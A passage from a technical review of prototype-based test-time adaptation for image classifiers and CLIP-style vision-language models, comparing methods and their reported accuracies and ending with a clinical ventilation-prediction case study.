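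In one comparison on CIFAR-100-C, a model that updated itself with the true labels of each batch, after predicting them, had 38.27% error, while the unlabelled method had 35.65%. This does not mean that prototypes are more informative than labels, because the supervised model had no layer penalty, had to learn slowly, and saw each image only once. On a second pass over the same images, its error was 7.41%.

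On collections of different kinds of images, the full method raised accuracy from 83.5% to 88.9% on PACS, from 65.6% to 69.2% on OfficeHome and from 47.1% to 49.5% on TerraIncognita. It beat T3A on all three. On VLCS it lowered accuracy from 77.4% to 77.0%, while T3A raised it to 79.4%.

### Squared distance and reliable inputs

An entropy loss pulls weakly on an embedding that is far from its prototype but clearly on one side of the decision boundary, whereas the pull of a squared-distance loss grows in proportion to the distance. *Mitigating the Bias in the Model for Continual Test-Time Adaptation* (Chung, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) adds the loss ‖f(x) − p_ŷ‖² to existing methods, where p_ŷ is the source prototype of the pseudo-label ŷ. The prototypes are computed before deployment as plain averages over at most 100,000 source images.

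Such a loss treats the pseudo-label as certain, so it is applied only to inputs whose prediction entropy is below 0.4 ln C, where C is the number of classes (0.28 for two classes). If the probabilities in the example above were the model's own, the filter would reject the inputs at 40° and 50° and accept those within about 35° of a prototype. This would avoid reinforcing the error at 50°, but the input at 40° would no longer be pulled toward its correct prototype. An input at 60° with a wrong pseudo-label would still pass.

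Chung and colleagues tested a ResNet-50 on the 15 corruptions of ImageNet-C one after another, followed by clean images, without resetting the model. EATA, which already filters its inputs and protects important weights, averaged 49.81% accuracy. Adding the source-prototype loss raised this to 50.80%. Adding instead a second loss, based on pseudo-prototypes that start as the classifier's weight vectors and slowly follow the local embeddings, gave 50.56%. Using both losses gave 51.32%, and removing the input filter lowered that result by only 0.2 points.

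The two losses helped far more when the underlying method was unstable, raising Tent's accuracy from 32.56% to 44.23%. When the corruptions came in random order, Tent alone fell to 14.50%, below the unadapted model's 21.65%, and adding the losses brought it to 44.61%. Preventing damage can therefore be the main benefit of prototypes for a method prone to drift. Accuracy still depended on batch size and was poor with batches of eight or fewer.

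The added losses also reduced EATA's expected calibration error. On its own, EATA gave a quarter of its predictions a confidence above 95% and predicted some classes much more often than others. With the losses, fewer predictions were that confident, and they were spread more evenly across classes. Accuracy improved even though the average entropy of the predictions rose. Many methods minimise entropy, but this result suggests that low entropy is a poor sign of successful adaptation.

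### Matching whole clusters

A prototype describes only the centre of a class. Su, Xu and Jia (2022), in *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training*, also store how far the source embeddings of each class spread in every direction. Their method, test-time anchored clustering (TTAC), treats each class as a Gaussian cloud with a mean and a covariance matrix. It builds a matching cloud from local embeddings and changes the encoder to reduce the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, a measure of how much two distributions differ. For embeddings with a single number, a source mean μ_s and spread σ_s, and a local mean μ_t and spread σ_t, the divergence is

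ln(σ_t/σ_s) + (σ_s² + (μ_t − μ_s)²) / (2σ_t²) − ½.

Moving one cloud by a distance of 1 gives a divergence of 0.5 when both clouds have a spread of 1, and a divergence of 2 when both have a spread of 0.5. TTAC therefore penalizes a shift in a compact class more than the same shift in a scattered one, whereas squared distance penalizes both equally. Optimal transport also matches whole groups, by pairing two sets of points so that the total distance between them is as low as possible.

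TTAC assigns test inputs to clusters by pseudo-label. It keeps a short queue of recent images and goes through them repeatedly, so it can reject an input whose predicted probability is low or has changed abruptly since earlier passes. Rejected inputs still contribute to a second divergence, between the overall source and test distributions, which needs no pseudo-labels. Su and colleagues set a minimum weight for new inputs in the running averages, so these inputs still have some influence however long the model has been running. A follow-up with the same main title, *Revisiting Realistic Test-Time Training* (2023), combines the clustering with self-training.

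The benefit of this extra detail is unclear. In tests by Chung and colleagues, adding TTAC to EATA raised accuracy on ImageNet-C to 51.05%, slightly less than their own simpler losses achieved. On CIFAR-100-C, it lowered accuracy from 68.06% to 67.09%. TTAC's computing time also varied widely between corruptions, because it estimates covariances only from confident inputs, and the number of those inputs changes. Storage could also be an obstacle. For 1,000 classes and embeddings of 2,048 numbers, the means take about 8 MB at 32-bit precision, but a full covariance matrix for every class would take almost 17 GB.

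### Prototypes learned without labels

Prototypes can also stand for clusters that are smaller than a class. *TTAPS* (Bartler, Bender et al., 2022) trains 300 of them together with the network, using a self-supervised method called SwAV. SwAV makes two altered copies of an image and describes each by its similarity to all the prototypes. The network learns to predict the description of one copy from the other. SwAV forces each batch to use the prototypes equally so that the images don't all gather at one. *TTAPS* also adds a loss that makes the classifier assign every prototype clearly to one class, with roughly the same number of prototypes per class.

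In use, TTAPS adapts to one image at a time:

1. Make a batch of 32 copies of the image and alter them at random.
2. Drop the requirement of equal use, since all the copies show the same object and should go to the same prototypes.
3. Take ten gradient steps on the encoder so that the copies agree on their prototypes.
4. Classify the image, then restore the original weights.

Because of the reset, the model can't learn from a run of similar images.

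Most of the improvement came from the new training. On CIFAR-10-C, average accuracy before any adaptation was 72.9% with ordinary training and 78.9% with the new training. The ten gradient steps raised it to 80.1%. They helped most with impulse noise, where accuracy rose from 56.4% to 62.4%, but slightly lowered accuracy on four of the 15 corruptions. On CIFAR-100-C, they raised accuracy from 45.4% to 45.6%, which is less than the variation between training runs. With 30 or 3,000 prototypes instead of 300, accuracy rose for the first few steps and then declined.

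### Limiting the update to a few directions

Adapting a whole encoder gives a wrong pseudo-label many ways to do damage. Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *The Golden Subspace*, reduce the number of directions in which embeddings can move. A linear classifier computes its scores as W f, where W contains one weight vector per class and f is the embedding. Moving f at right angles to all these vectors leaves every score unchanged. If the scores of a batch should change by ΔY, the smallest change in embeddings that achieves this is

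ΔF = ΔY (Wᵀ)⁺,

where ⁺ denotes the pseudoinverse, a substitute for the inverse that also exists for matrices that are not square. This change lies entirely in the space spanned by the weight vectors. With ten classes, that space has at most ten dimensions, even if the embedding has hundreds.

Their method, GOLD, uses 64 directions, the columns of a matrix V. It replaces each embedding with

f + V(S ⊙ Vᵀf),

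where S contains one scaling factor per direction and ⊙ multiplies number by number. When S is zero, nothing changes. The directions start from those that matter most to the classifier and then gradually follow the ones to which confident local predictions are most sensitive. After each batch, GOLD takes a single gradient step on S and on some normalisation parameters. Lai and colleagues describe the encoder as frozen, but this step does change a small part of it.

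GOLD gets part of its training signal from fixed source prototypes. It finds the prototype nearest to each embedding and raises the embedding's similarity to that prototype relative to all the others, for both the image and an altered copy. The rest of the signal comes from agreement with a teacher, a copy of the model whose weights are a slowly updated average of past weights.

Lai and colleagues presented the 15 corruptions in sequence without resetting the model. GOLD had an average error of 14.1% on CIFAR-10-C, 28.6% on CIFAR-100-C and 59.3% on ImageNet-C, compared with 16.2%, 32.5% and 62.7% for CoTTA. Removing the prototype loss raised GOLD's error by 0.94, 0.21 and 0.55 points, so the prototypes account for only part of its advantage. The results were less consistent on simulated driving scenes, again measured by the overlap between predicted and true regions. GOLD raised the overlap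 from 24.7% to 34.5% when the car moved from a city to a motorway, but lowered it from 71.8% to 71.0% when clear weather turned to rain.

### Prototypes that follow the encoder

The prototypes described so far in this section stay fixed during use. Once the encoder changes, a stored prototype may no longer lie where the encoder would now place source images of that class. In *Distilling Image Prototypes for Guided Test-Time Adaptation*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026) consider this a basic flaw and store a small set of synthetic images instead of embeddings. For every batch, their method, DIPTTA, passes these images through the current encoder and averages the resulting embeddings to get new prototypes.

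Preparing the synthetic images takes two nested loops. The inner loop trains a copy of the model on them. The outer loop measures how well this copy classifies real source images, then adjusts the synthetic images' pixels so that a model trained on them classifies better. The finished images don't need to look natural, because they only need to train a model almost as well as the full dataset would.

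Fixed prototypes may not be a flaw. If the classifier hardly changes, local embeddings should return to where they were during training, and a fixed prototype marks that place. A prototype that moves with the encoder no longer limits the encoder's drift. To compensate, DIPTTA adds a loss that keeps the classifier correct on the updated prototypes, so that the encoder and classifier can move together.

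In the experiments, fresh prototypes gave slightly less error than fixed ones when the rest of the method stayed the same, with differences of 0.3 to 2.6 percentage points across eight combinations of dataset, network and setting. The largest difference was on ImageNet-R, a collection of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of objects, where a vision transformer's error fell from 37.9% to 35.3%. On the sequence of corruptions that Lai and colleagues used, DIPTTA had 13.9%, 27.8% and 58.4% error on the three benchmarks, slightly less than GOLD on each. However, DIPTTA took 12.2 seconds to process a batch of 200 ImageNet-C images, compared with 7.1 for Tent and 3.2 without adaptation.

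### Moving the embedding instead of the encoder

In the reverse approach, the model stays as it is and each new sample moves toward the source distribution. Xiao, Zhen and colleagues (2023), in *Energy-Based Test Sample Adaptation for Domain Generalization*, train an energy function E along with the classifier. It assigns low values to embeddings that are typical of the source data and high values to others. A new embedding x then moves downhill in small steps:

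x ← x − (λ/2) ∂E/∂x + ε,

where λ is the step size and ε is random noise with variance λ. This procedure is known as Langevin dynamics. It operates on the encoder's output, so the image itself does not change.

After enough steps, the embedding looks like a random draw from the source data, wherever it started. It would then be easy to classify, but the predicted class would be useless because the embedding could have ended up in any class. Xiao and colleagues therefore compute a second set of numbers from the original embedding to carry information about its class, and hold these numbers fixed while the embedding moves. During training, they bring these numbers close to those computed from the average embedding of the true class, so this method also uses class prototypes.

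The model needs several source domains, such as photographs, paintings and cartoons. It learns an energy function for each domain by training on samples from the others. At test time, it moves every new embedding toward each source domain in turn and averages the predictions. It handles each input independently, but can still misclassify an input that already resembles the wrong class. In the circle example, the fixed numbers for the input at 50° would probably indicate class 2, so the steps that lower the energy would move the embedding toward that class.

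### What "source-free" means

Papers on test-time adaptation often describe their methods as source-free, which usually means that the method does not read source data during use. Most of the methods above need source data beforehand, in different amounts. The last column of this table compares error without and with the prototype component or, for TTAPS, before and after adaptation. The settings differ, so the rows do not form a ranking.

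| Method | Prepared from source data | Changed during use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Prototypes, projector, layer penalties | All weights | 37.8% → 35.7% (CIFAR-100-C) |
| Chung and colleagues, with EATA | Class means | Normalisation parameters | 50.2% → 49.2% (ImageNet-C) |
| TTAC, with EATA | Class and overall means and covariances | Normalisation parameters | 50.2% → 49.0% (ImageNet-C) |
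| TTAPS | 300 prototypes, learned in training | Encoder, then reset | 21.1% → 19.9% (CIFAR-10-C) |
| GOLD | Class means | 64 scaling factors, some normalisation parameters | 15.1% → 14.1% (CIFAR-10-C) |
| DIPTTA, fixed to fresh prototypes | Synthetic images | Encoder and classifier | 17.2% → 16.4% (CIFAR-10-C) |

Lai and colleagues call GOLD source-free, although its prototypes are averages over every source example. Choi and colleagues state more explicitly that their method requires source data before deployment, and that it suits models trained on public datasets or deployed by the owner of the data. Su and colleagues separate two further questions that the term "source-free" doesn't answer: whether developers have to change the original training, and whether the method may go through all the local data before it predicts.

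A hospital that buys a finished model can use Tent or T3A with the model alone. For the methods of Choi, Chung, Su and Lai, it also needs a file from the vendor, who can compute it from the source data after training but must recompute it whenever the encoder is retrained. TTAPS and the energy-based method, like test-time training, need a model that the vendor trained for the purpose.

A hospital without such a file could use the classifier's weight vectors as prototypes, but they are a poor substitute in some networks. Choi and colleagues tried this with ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100-C and got 39.89% error, compared with 36.34% for prototypes averaged from source embeddings and 37.76% without the prototype terms. With WideResNet-28-10 on CIFAR-10-C, the two kinds of prototype did equally well.

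Source statistics also raise a privacy question. Su and colleagues state that class means and covariances leak no private information, but they do not test this. A class mean over thousands of patients reveals little about any one of them, but if only one patient in the source data has a rare disease, the mean for that class is that patient's embedding. Synthetic images need similar care, and DIPTTA's preparation includes an optional step to keep them from looking too much like the originals.

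## How does this work in models that link images and text?

A hospital that has no prototype file from its vendor can still get prototypes if the model links images and text. The best-known such model is CLIP, which OpenAI trained on millions of images and their captions. It has an image encoder and a text encoder, whose embeddings share one space. After training, each image has a higher cosine similarity to its own caption than to the captions of other images.

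To build a classifier, an operator writes a short text prompt for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". The text encoder turns each prompt into an embedding t_c, which serves as the prototype of class c. A new image with embedding f then gets its class probabilities from the usual softmax over the cosine similarities between f and these prototypes.

The classifier can be built without collecting images of any class, and adding a class takes only another prompt. Researchers call its predictions zero-shot. CLIP's temperature is 0.01, so with two classes, a lead of only 0.02 in similarity gives the nearer class 88% of the probability.

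### Why text is an imperfect anchor

CLIP learns to place an image closer to the right caption than to the wrong ones, but the two embeddings do not have to coincide. A photograph also contains a background, lighting and a style that a short prompt leaves out. In practice, images and texts occupy separate regions of the embedding space, which researchers call the modality gap. The gap does not cause errors as long as the correct text is still the closest one to the image. But a distribution shift moves the image embeddings and not the text embeddings, so a wrong text may become the closest.

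The wording of the prompts also changes the prototypes. In *Just Shift It*, Sui, Wang and Yeung-Levy (2024) tested CLIP on ten datasets, including flowers, pets, cars, aircraft, textures and satellite images. Average accuracy rose from 63.5% with one prompt per class to 65.9% when they averaged the embeddings of many standard prompts and of class descriptions written by GPT-4. Some papers compare an adapted model given good prompts with an unadapted model given a single prompt, which makes adaptation look more effective than it is.

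### Shifting the prototypes for one image

Sui and colleagues' method, Test-Time Prototype Shifting, adapts the text prototypes to each image separately:

1. Make 63 random crops of the image, and encode them together with the original.
2. Give each class a shift vector s_c, which starts at zero, and use the prototype p_c = (t_c + s_c)/‖t_c + s_c‖ to compute class probabilities for all 64 views.
3. Keep the 10% of views with the lowest entropy, and average their probabilities.
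4. Take one gradient step on the shift vectors to lower the entropy of this average.
5. Classify the original image with the shifted prototypes, then discard the shifts.

If the confident views disagree, their average prediction has high entropy. The step therefore favours prototypes on which the views agree, although they may agree on the wrong class. The optimiser, AdamW, changes each number by roughly the learning rate in its first step, almost regardless of the size of the gradient. With 512 numbers and the learning rate of 0.005 used for ImageNet, each shift has a length of about 0.11, compared with 1 for the prototype. How far a prototype moves therefore depends more on the learning rate than on how badly the prototype fits.

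The tests covered the same ten datasets, ImageNet, and four ImageNet variants: newly collected photographs, sketches, artistic renditions, and photographs chosen because they fool classifiers.

| Prototypes | ImageNet | Four variants | Ten datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| One prompt | 66.7% | 57.2% | 63.5% |
| One prompt, shifted | 68.8% | 61.6% | 64.4% |
| Many prompts and descriptions | 69.5% | 59.9% | 65.9% |
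| Many prompts and descriptions, shifted | 71.5% | 64.2% | 67.0% |

The full method beat plain CLIP by 7 points on the ImageNet variants, but 2.7 of those points came from better prompts. On the ten datasets, the shift itself added only about one point. A more flexible version, which used a learned layer to compute the changes to the prototypes, had only 0.09% accuracy on ImageNet, about the same as random guessing.

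The method took about 65 milliseconds per image, regardless of the number of classes. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT), an earlier method that adjusts the prompt, needed more than ten times as much time and memory on ImageNet because it computes gradients through the text encoder. But shifting still requires the image encoder to process 64 views of each image, and the method doesn't use what it learned from one image on the next.

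### Remembering confident images

*Efficient Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Karmanov, Guan and colleagues, 2024) presents TDA, which carries information from one image to the next without computing gradients. TDA adapts Tip-Adapter, an older method that stores a few labelled images of each class and compares new images with them. TDA replaces the labelled images with local ones and their pseudo-labels (*Generalizing vision-language models to novel domains*, 2025).

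A positive cache holds a few low-entropy embeddings for each predicted class, much like T3A's support sets. A negative cache holds uncertain images, with a record of classes they probably do not show. *Training-Free Active Test-Time Adaptation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) gives the class scores as

f Tᵀ + A(f Q_pᵀ) L_p − A(f Q_nᵀ) L_n.

The rows of T are the text prototypes. Q_p and Q_n contain the stored embeddings, and L_p and L_n contain their positive and negative labels. The function A(z) = α exp(−β(1 − z)) gives more weight to stored images that are closer to the new one. With β = 5, a stored image with a similarity of 0.9 to the new image has 61% of the influence of an identical one, and a stored image with a similarity of 0.5 has 8%. Unlike T3A, TDA keeps the original classifier's scores and only adds to them.

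TDA improves accuracy far more on some datasets than on others. *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that it raised CLIP's average accuracy on the ten datasets from 65.6% to 68.0%. Most of this gain came from EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, where accuracy rose from 47.7% to 62.5%. The average gain on the other nine was 0.9 points.

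Chen, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Cache Enhanced Prototype Learning for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models*, attribute TDA's uneven gains to how tightly the images of each class cluster. They found a correlation above 0.8 between this compactness and TDA's gain. Classes were compact in EuroSAT but scattered in the aircraft dataset, where TDA hardly helped. A few stored images represent a compact class well but cover only part of a scattered one. The correlation is based on about a dozen datasets, so other differences between them could contribute.

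Their own method, MCP, adds a third cache that selects for compactness. It computes a centre for each class,

μ_c = 0.8 v_c + 0.2 t_c,

where v_c is the average of the stored image embeddings and t_c the average text embedding. To enter this "align cache", a new image must have lower entropy than the most uncertain member and also lie closer to the centre. MCP also rechecks uncertain images against the other caches before using them as negative examples. A variant, MCP++, adds learned corrections to the text and image prototypes and takes one gradient step per image, using 32 views.

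MCP reached 72.0% on the ten datasets and MCP++ 72.6%, compared with 63.6% for CLIP. On the four ImageNet variants they reached 65.1% and 65.4%, compared with 57.2%. But Chen and colleagues also used richer prompts than the baseline had. When they compared scoring rules, the full combination added 4.2 points on the ten datasets, about half the total gain over CLIP. They also tuned the weights of the score's three parts for each task, which an operator without labels could not do.

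The extra caches contributed little on ImageNet. MCP++ reached 72.47% accuracy with the low-entropy cache alone and 72.64% with all three. Adding only the negative cache to the low-entropy cache lowered accuracy to 71.73%.

### One running prototype per class

Huang and colleagues argue against using caches at all. A cache has a fixed size per class, so searching it takes longer as the number of classes grows. It also starts nearly empty, and on a dataset of pet breeds, the cache-based methods needed more than 1,000 images before they outperformed plain CLIP. A cache can also keep a wrong entry with low entropy indefinitely, while it discards useful images that are harder to classify. On Caltech101, a collection of everyday objects, accuracy declined as the stream went on.

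Their alternative, PTA, summarises all past images in one running prototype P_c per class, which starts at zero. For each new image, CLIP's original classifier computes the probability s_c of every class, and PTA updates all the prototypes:

β_c = 1 − exp(−s_c/h), with h = 20,

P_c ← (1 − β_c) P_c + β_c f.

PTA uses each image to update several classes in proportion to their plausibility, instead of assigning it a single pseudo-label. A class with a probability of 1 gets a weight of 0.049, so even a very confident prediction moves its prototype only slightly. As in T3A, the probabilities used for updates always come from the original classifier.

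PTA then mixes in the text embedding with a small weight, w = 0.01:

P′_c = (1 − w) P_c + w t_c.

The method computes a second set of probabilities from the similarities to P′_c and adds them to CLIP's own. The formula here uses the original text embedding, in line with the stated aim of keeping the prototypes anchored to text. The printed version uses the previous mixture instead, which would make the text's influence fade almost completely after a few images.

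The small weight on the text still matters because P_c starts at zero. After one image with a probability of 1 for the class, the image part has a length of 0.048 and the text part 0.01, so the image outweighs the text about five to one. If that probability were only 0.01, the text would outweigh the image about twenty to one. Each prototype therefore depends less on text and more on images as evidence for its class accumulates.

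Results barely changed for values of w from 0.0001 to 0.01. When w was zero, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 0.10%. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the prototypes losing their ability to separate classes. But a model that always gives the same answer would also score 0.10% on 1,000 equally common classes. A numerical fault, such as dividing by the length of a prototype that is still zero, could therefore produce the same figure.

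Huang and colleagues compared several methods on one graphics card. One was Dual Prototype Evolving, which updates text and image prototypes together and learns a correction for each image (Zhang, Stepputtis and colleagues, 2024, *Dual Prototype Evolving for Test-Time Generalization of Vision-Language Models*).

| Method | Accuracy, ten datasets | Images per second, ImageNet | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
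| CLIP | 65.6% | 89.3 | 732 MiB |
| TPT | 65.1% | 1.1 | 19,997 MiB |
| Dual Prototype Evolving | 69.4% | 3.8 | 6,538 MiB |
| TDA | 68.0% | 44.6 | 762 MiB |
| ADAPT | 68.7% | 12.9 | 892 MiB |
| PTA | 69.4% | 81.8 | 744 MiB |

The accuracies of TPT and Dual Prototype Evolving come from their original papers, which used different prompts. PTA's clearest advantage is speed. It processes about twice as many images per second as TDA, though it uses only 18 MiB less memory. Its accuracy gains are also spread more evenly than TDA's, averaging 2.6 points on the nine datasets other than EuroSAT.

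On the four ImageNet variants, PTA averaged 64.5%, slightly below the 65.0% of BoostAdapter, a slower cache-based method. The results table lists plain CLIP at 57.2%, the same as Sui and colleagues obtained with a single prompt. Their unadapted model reached 59.4% with the standard set of prompts, which PTA uses. About two points of PTA's seven-point gain over plain CLIP therefore probably come from the prompts.

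To test whether early mistakes do lasting damage, Huang and colleagues moved images that CLIP had confidently misclassified to the start of the stream. Average accuracy changed by no more than 0.1 points. When the classes arrived one after another, PTA averaged 67.5% accuracy over 11 datasets, compared with 66.6% for TDA and 65.1% for CLIP. For that experiment, they raised h to 1,000 and lowered w to 0.001, which made the prototypes change much more slowly, but an operator may not know in advance which kind of stream to expect. Huang and colleagues also warn that the prototypes can absorb misleading local patterns and retain outdated information after an abrupt shift.

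### Why zero-shot predictions make poor pseudo-labels

TDA, MCP and PTA all rely on CLIP's zero-shot predictions to decide which class an image should inform. In *Subspace Alignment for Vision-Language Model Test-time Adaptation*, Zeng, Bao and colleagues (2026) examine why these predictions fail under strong shifts. They compare the main directions of variation in the image embeddings and the text embeddings. The angles between the two sets of directions grew with the strength of the shift and were larger for wrong predictions than for correct ones. As a group, the image embeddings had rotated away from the text embeddings, so many predictions were wrong for the same reason.

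Zeng and colleagues also attribute CLIP's errors to visual details unrelated to the task, as when CLIP mistakes a dog against a blue sky for a bird. They find that a smaller share of the image embedding lies within the space spanned by the class text embeddings when the prediction is wrong.

Their method, SubTTA, first corrects the rotation. Let B_T and B_V contain the r main directions of the text and image embeddings, as rows of length 1 at right angles to one another. SubTTA changes the normalisation layers of the image encoder to lower

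r − ‖B_T B_Vᵀ‖² = Σ sin² θ_i,

where the θ_i are the angles between the two subspaces. The loss is zero when the subspaces coincide, whichever directions one uses to describe them. SubTTA then projects each image embedding v onto the text subspace, replacing it with v B_Tᵀ B_T, and applies an existing adaptation loss.

Zeng and colleagues report these accuracies under the strongest corruption. BATCLIP, an earlier method, adapts CLIP by working on clusters of embeddings.

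| Method | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 24.5% | 61.2% | 35.8% |
| TDA | 26.2% | 62.4% | 36.7% |
| Tent | 25.2% | 61.9% | 37.0% |
| BATCLIP | 30.1% | 73.8% | 42.2% |
| SubTTA | 32.2% | 76.3% | 44.5% |

As with T3A, storing local embeddings did little against corruptions, while changing the encoder could help much more. Tent's average was modest but included large losses. Under Gaussian noise on ImageNet-C, it lowered accuracy from 11.1% to 5.2%, which is consistent with it reinforcing wrong pseudo-labels.

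The account of visual details is less convincing. As in GOLD, only the part of an embedding within the span of the class vectors, here the texts, affects the choice of class. If a blue sky changes the prediction from dog to bird, its effect must lie inside that span, so projecting onto the full span cannot remove it. The projection can still help by dropping the weaker text directions, or by giving cleaner embeddings to a loss that compares images with one another. Its benefit also depends on the alignment step, since projection without alignment lowered Tent's accuracy.

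SubTTA added an average of only 0.56 points to existing methods on natural and stylistic shifts. Its estimate of the image directions was unreliable with batches of 16. It gained less than one point when adapting to one image at a time using a memory of recent images. It also needs the model's gradients, so it can't adapt a closed model available only through a programming interface.

### Labelling every pixel

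Segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, for instance to separate road from pavement. CLIP learned from whole images, so its predictions for small patches are noisy. Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Prototype Adaptation for Open-Vocabulary Semantic Segmentation*, correct them with prototypes that contain no text. They use DINOv2, a network trained on images alone, as a second encoder:

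1. Run an existing CLIP-based segmentation model on a pool of unlabelled local images.
2. Select pixels as examples of class c if c is the most likely class and its probability exceeds 2/C, where C is the number of classes.
3. Average the DINOv2 embeddings of these pixels to obtain the prototype of the class. Skip classes with fewer than five such pixels.
4. For each pixel of a new image, compute the cosine similarity to every prototype and subtract the average over the classes. Multiply the result by 2.5 and add it to the logarithm of the original probability.

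In the last step, a lead of 0.2 in similarity multiplies the odds in favour of a class by about 1.6. The comparison is between images, so the modality gap affects only the pseudo-labels. With 20 classes, a pseudo-label needs a probability of only 10%. The method relies on errors averaging out over many pixels, but they will not if the model regularly mistakes one class for another.

On eight benchmarks, the method raised the average overlap between predicted and true regions for all five models tested with the same size of CLIP encoder. Gains ranged from 1.9 points, for a model that started at 46.5%, to 3.7 points, for one that started at 38.2%. On most benchmarks, a pool of about a tenth of the local images was enough. A site must collect that pool before it starts, but the prototypes then stay fixed, so each prediction does not depend on which images came before it.

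### Borrowing prototypes from similar sites

A small clinic may not see enough images to build good prototypes. Bao, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Latte*, let several sites, which they call clients, help one another without exchanging images. Each client keeps a local memory of low-entropy embeddings for each class. From time to time, it computes a weighted average of those embeddings,

g_c = normalize(Σ exp(−γ H(m)) m),

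where m is a stored embedding, H(m) its prediction entropy and γ a setting that reduces the influence of uncertain examples. "Normalize" means scaling to length 1. The client uploads g_c to a server, which returns the most similar prototypes for that class from other clients.

To classify a new image with embedding f, the client pools the borrowed prototypes with its own embeddings and keeps the most certain ones. It gives each one, m, a weight of exp(β f · m) exp(−γ H(m)) and averages them into one prototype per class. It then adds the image's similarity to each class prototype to CLIP's score for that class. A borrowed prototype that does not resemble the image therefore has little influence.

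Bao and colleagues divided the images of each domain in VLCS and TerraIncognita among ten clients, which made 40 clients per benchmark. On VLCS, Latte raised accuracy from 80.8% to 82.6%. TDA reached 81.4% when each client used only its own images, and 80.3% when all clients shared one memory, slightly worse than no adaptation. The results on TerraIncognita differed sharply between the four camera locations:

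| Method | L100 | L38 | L43 | L46 | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 42.0% | 28.3% | 35.8% | 26.8% | 31.8% |
| TDA, separate memories | 40.5% | 32.7% | 36.2% | 30.4% | 34.2% |
| TDA, one shared memory | 41.8% | 39.6% | 35.4% | 26.9% | 36.2% |
| Latte | 39.5% | 51.5% | 33.4% | 30.1% | 41.0% |

Most of Latte's gain came from one location, and two locations did worse than with no adaptation. Clinics that did worse would not see this in an average over all sites. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, all four locations improved, and overall accuracy rose from 23.2% to 41.5%. The gains on corrupted images were smaller, at 2.7 points on CIFAR-10-C and 0.6 points on CIFAR-100-C.

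Exchanging prototypes requires little data. On CIFAR-100-C, one exchange took 614 kilobytes, the size of three sets of 100 prototypes with 512 numbers each, compared with 172 megabytes for sending the image encoder once. Accuracy on TerraIncognita hardly changed when clients exchanged prototypes only once every 50 images. Clients can also keep working offline with the prototypes they have. However, the uploaded prototypes raise the same privacy problem as stored class means when a client has only one image of a rare class.

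Bao and colleagues also prove a bound on Latte's error for two classes. Suppose that each client has seen N images, that n clients share the same distribution, and that k is the size of the memory. With probability 1 − δ, for large enough N, the error is at most

ε + O(((k + log(1/δ)) / (nN))^(1/(d+1))),

where d is the number of dimensions and ε is an error no larger than that of the zero-shot classifier. More clients with the same distribution lower the bound, and clients with very different distributions do not raise it.

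Like AdaNPC's bound, this one is weak in high dimensions. With 512 dimensions, increasing the number of similar clients tenfold shrinks the last term by less than half a percent. A faster rate applies only if ε is zero. The proof also assumes that the class centres of dissimilar clients are more than 4 apart, but CLIP embeddings are scaled to length 1, so they can be at most 2 apart. The bound does not cover moderately different clients, which are the most likely source of misleading prototypes.

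COTE, which Zhu, Bai and colleagues describe in *Controllable Federated Prompt Learning at Test Time*, requires more preparation but no communication during use. Before deployment, the clients train a global prompt together, and each refines a local copy on its own labelled data. These prompts are learned vectors that replace phrases such as "a photo of a". During use, each client chooses among the global prompt, its local prompt and CLIP's original prompt.

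COTE chooses a prompt based on how evenly the pseudo-labels are spread over the classes. It combines three measures of evenness into a score M and compares it with M*, the score for a perfectly even spread over the classes that appear. If M is greater than λM*, where λ is a setting between 0 and 1, COTE uses the global prompt for confident images and the original prompt for uncertain ones. Otherwise it uses the local prompt for both. It then refines the chosen prompt with gradient steps, using pseudo-labels for confident images and altered views for uncertain ones.

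Zhu and colleagues report consistent improvements on several benchmarks. But the rule responds to class frequencies, which can change without any change in the images. Suppose there are ten classes and a client's predictions are split 90% to 10% between two of them. M is then 19% of M*, so COTE chooses the local prompt for any λ above 0.19. It could do the same for a laboratory whose blood samples are mostly neutrophils, even if the laboratory's images looked like everyone else's.

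## What happens at a hospital the model has never seen?

AdaTTT (adaptive test-time training), which Lu and Nemati presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, is meant to recover some of the accuracy that Vent.io lost on patients from elsewhere. It makes the same hourly prediction as Vent.io, but it combines test-time training with four stored source prototypes and needs no local labels.

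### The patients

Lu and Nemati trained the model on one hospital's records and tested it on three other groups of patients:

| Group | Period | Intensive-care stays | Ventilated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site A, development | 2016 to 2023 | 24,943 | 1,308 (5.2%) |
| Site A, test | January to June 2024 | 1,835 | 104 (5.7%) |
| Site B, test | January 2023 to August 2024 | 2,564 | 141 (5.5%) |
| MIMIC-IV, test | Sample of the public database | 2,069 | 244 (11.8%) |

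Only Site B and MIMIC-IV are outside hospitals. The test at Site A measures how the model copes with newer patients at home.

To save computing time, Lu and Nemati took a sample of the 35,534 MIMIC-IV stays from the Vent.io study. They describe the sampling as random, but the sample contains only 244 ventilated patients. Because 15.4% of the full set needed ventilation, a random sample of this size should contain about 319, give or take 16. Further selection or a change in the labels probably contributed to the difference.

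The full MIMIC-IV set also differs from the San Diego data in which patients are ventilated. Lam and colleagues report that ventilated patients had a median SOFA score (a measure of organ failure) of 8 in San Diego and 2 in MIMIC-IV. Ventilation began a median of 28 hours after admission in San Diego and 10 hours in MIMIC-IV. The label may therefore mark different kinds of patients in the two places, which would be a form of concept shift.

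### Training the model and its prototypes

Each hourly input has 142 clinical values, including vital signs, laboratory results, medications and existing illnesses. Another 150 values describe recent trends in the vital signs and laboratory results, such as the change since the last measurement. The first layer gives older measurements less weight. The encoder then computes an embedding z, which feeds two heads. One estimates the risk of ventilation, and the other reconstructs the original input after some of its values have been replaced with random ones.

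AdaTTT chooses the values to replace according to their relevance to the main task. For input value j, the relevance is

I_j = average over the source data of |x_j · ∂Y/∂x_j|,

where Y is the predicted risk. AdaTTT rescales these scores to run from 0 to 1 and uses them as probabilities of replacement. The most relevant value is then replaced every time and the least relevant one never, so the encoder practises mainly on the values that matter for ventilation.

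The four prototypes are learned at the same time as the network. Two terms in the training loss shape them:

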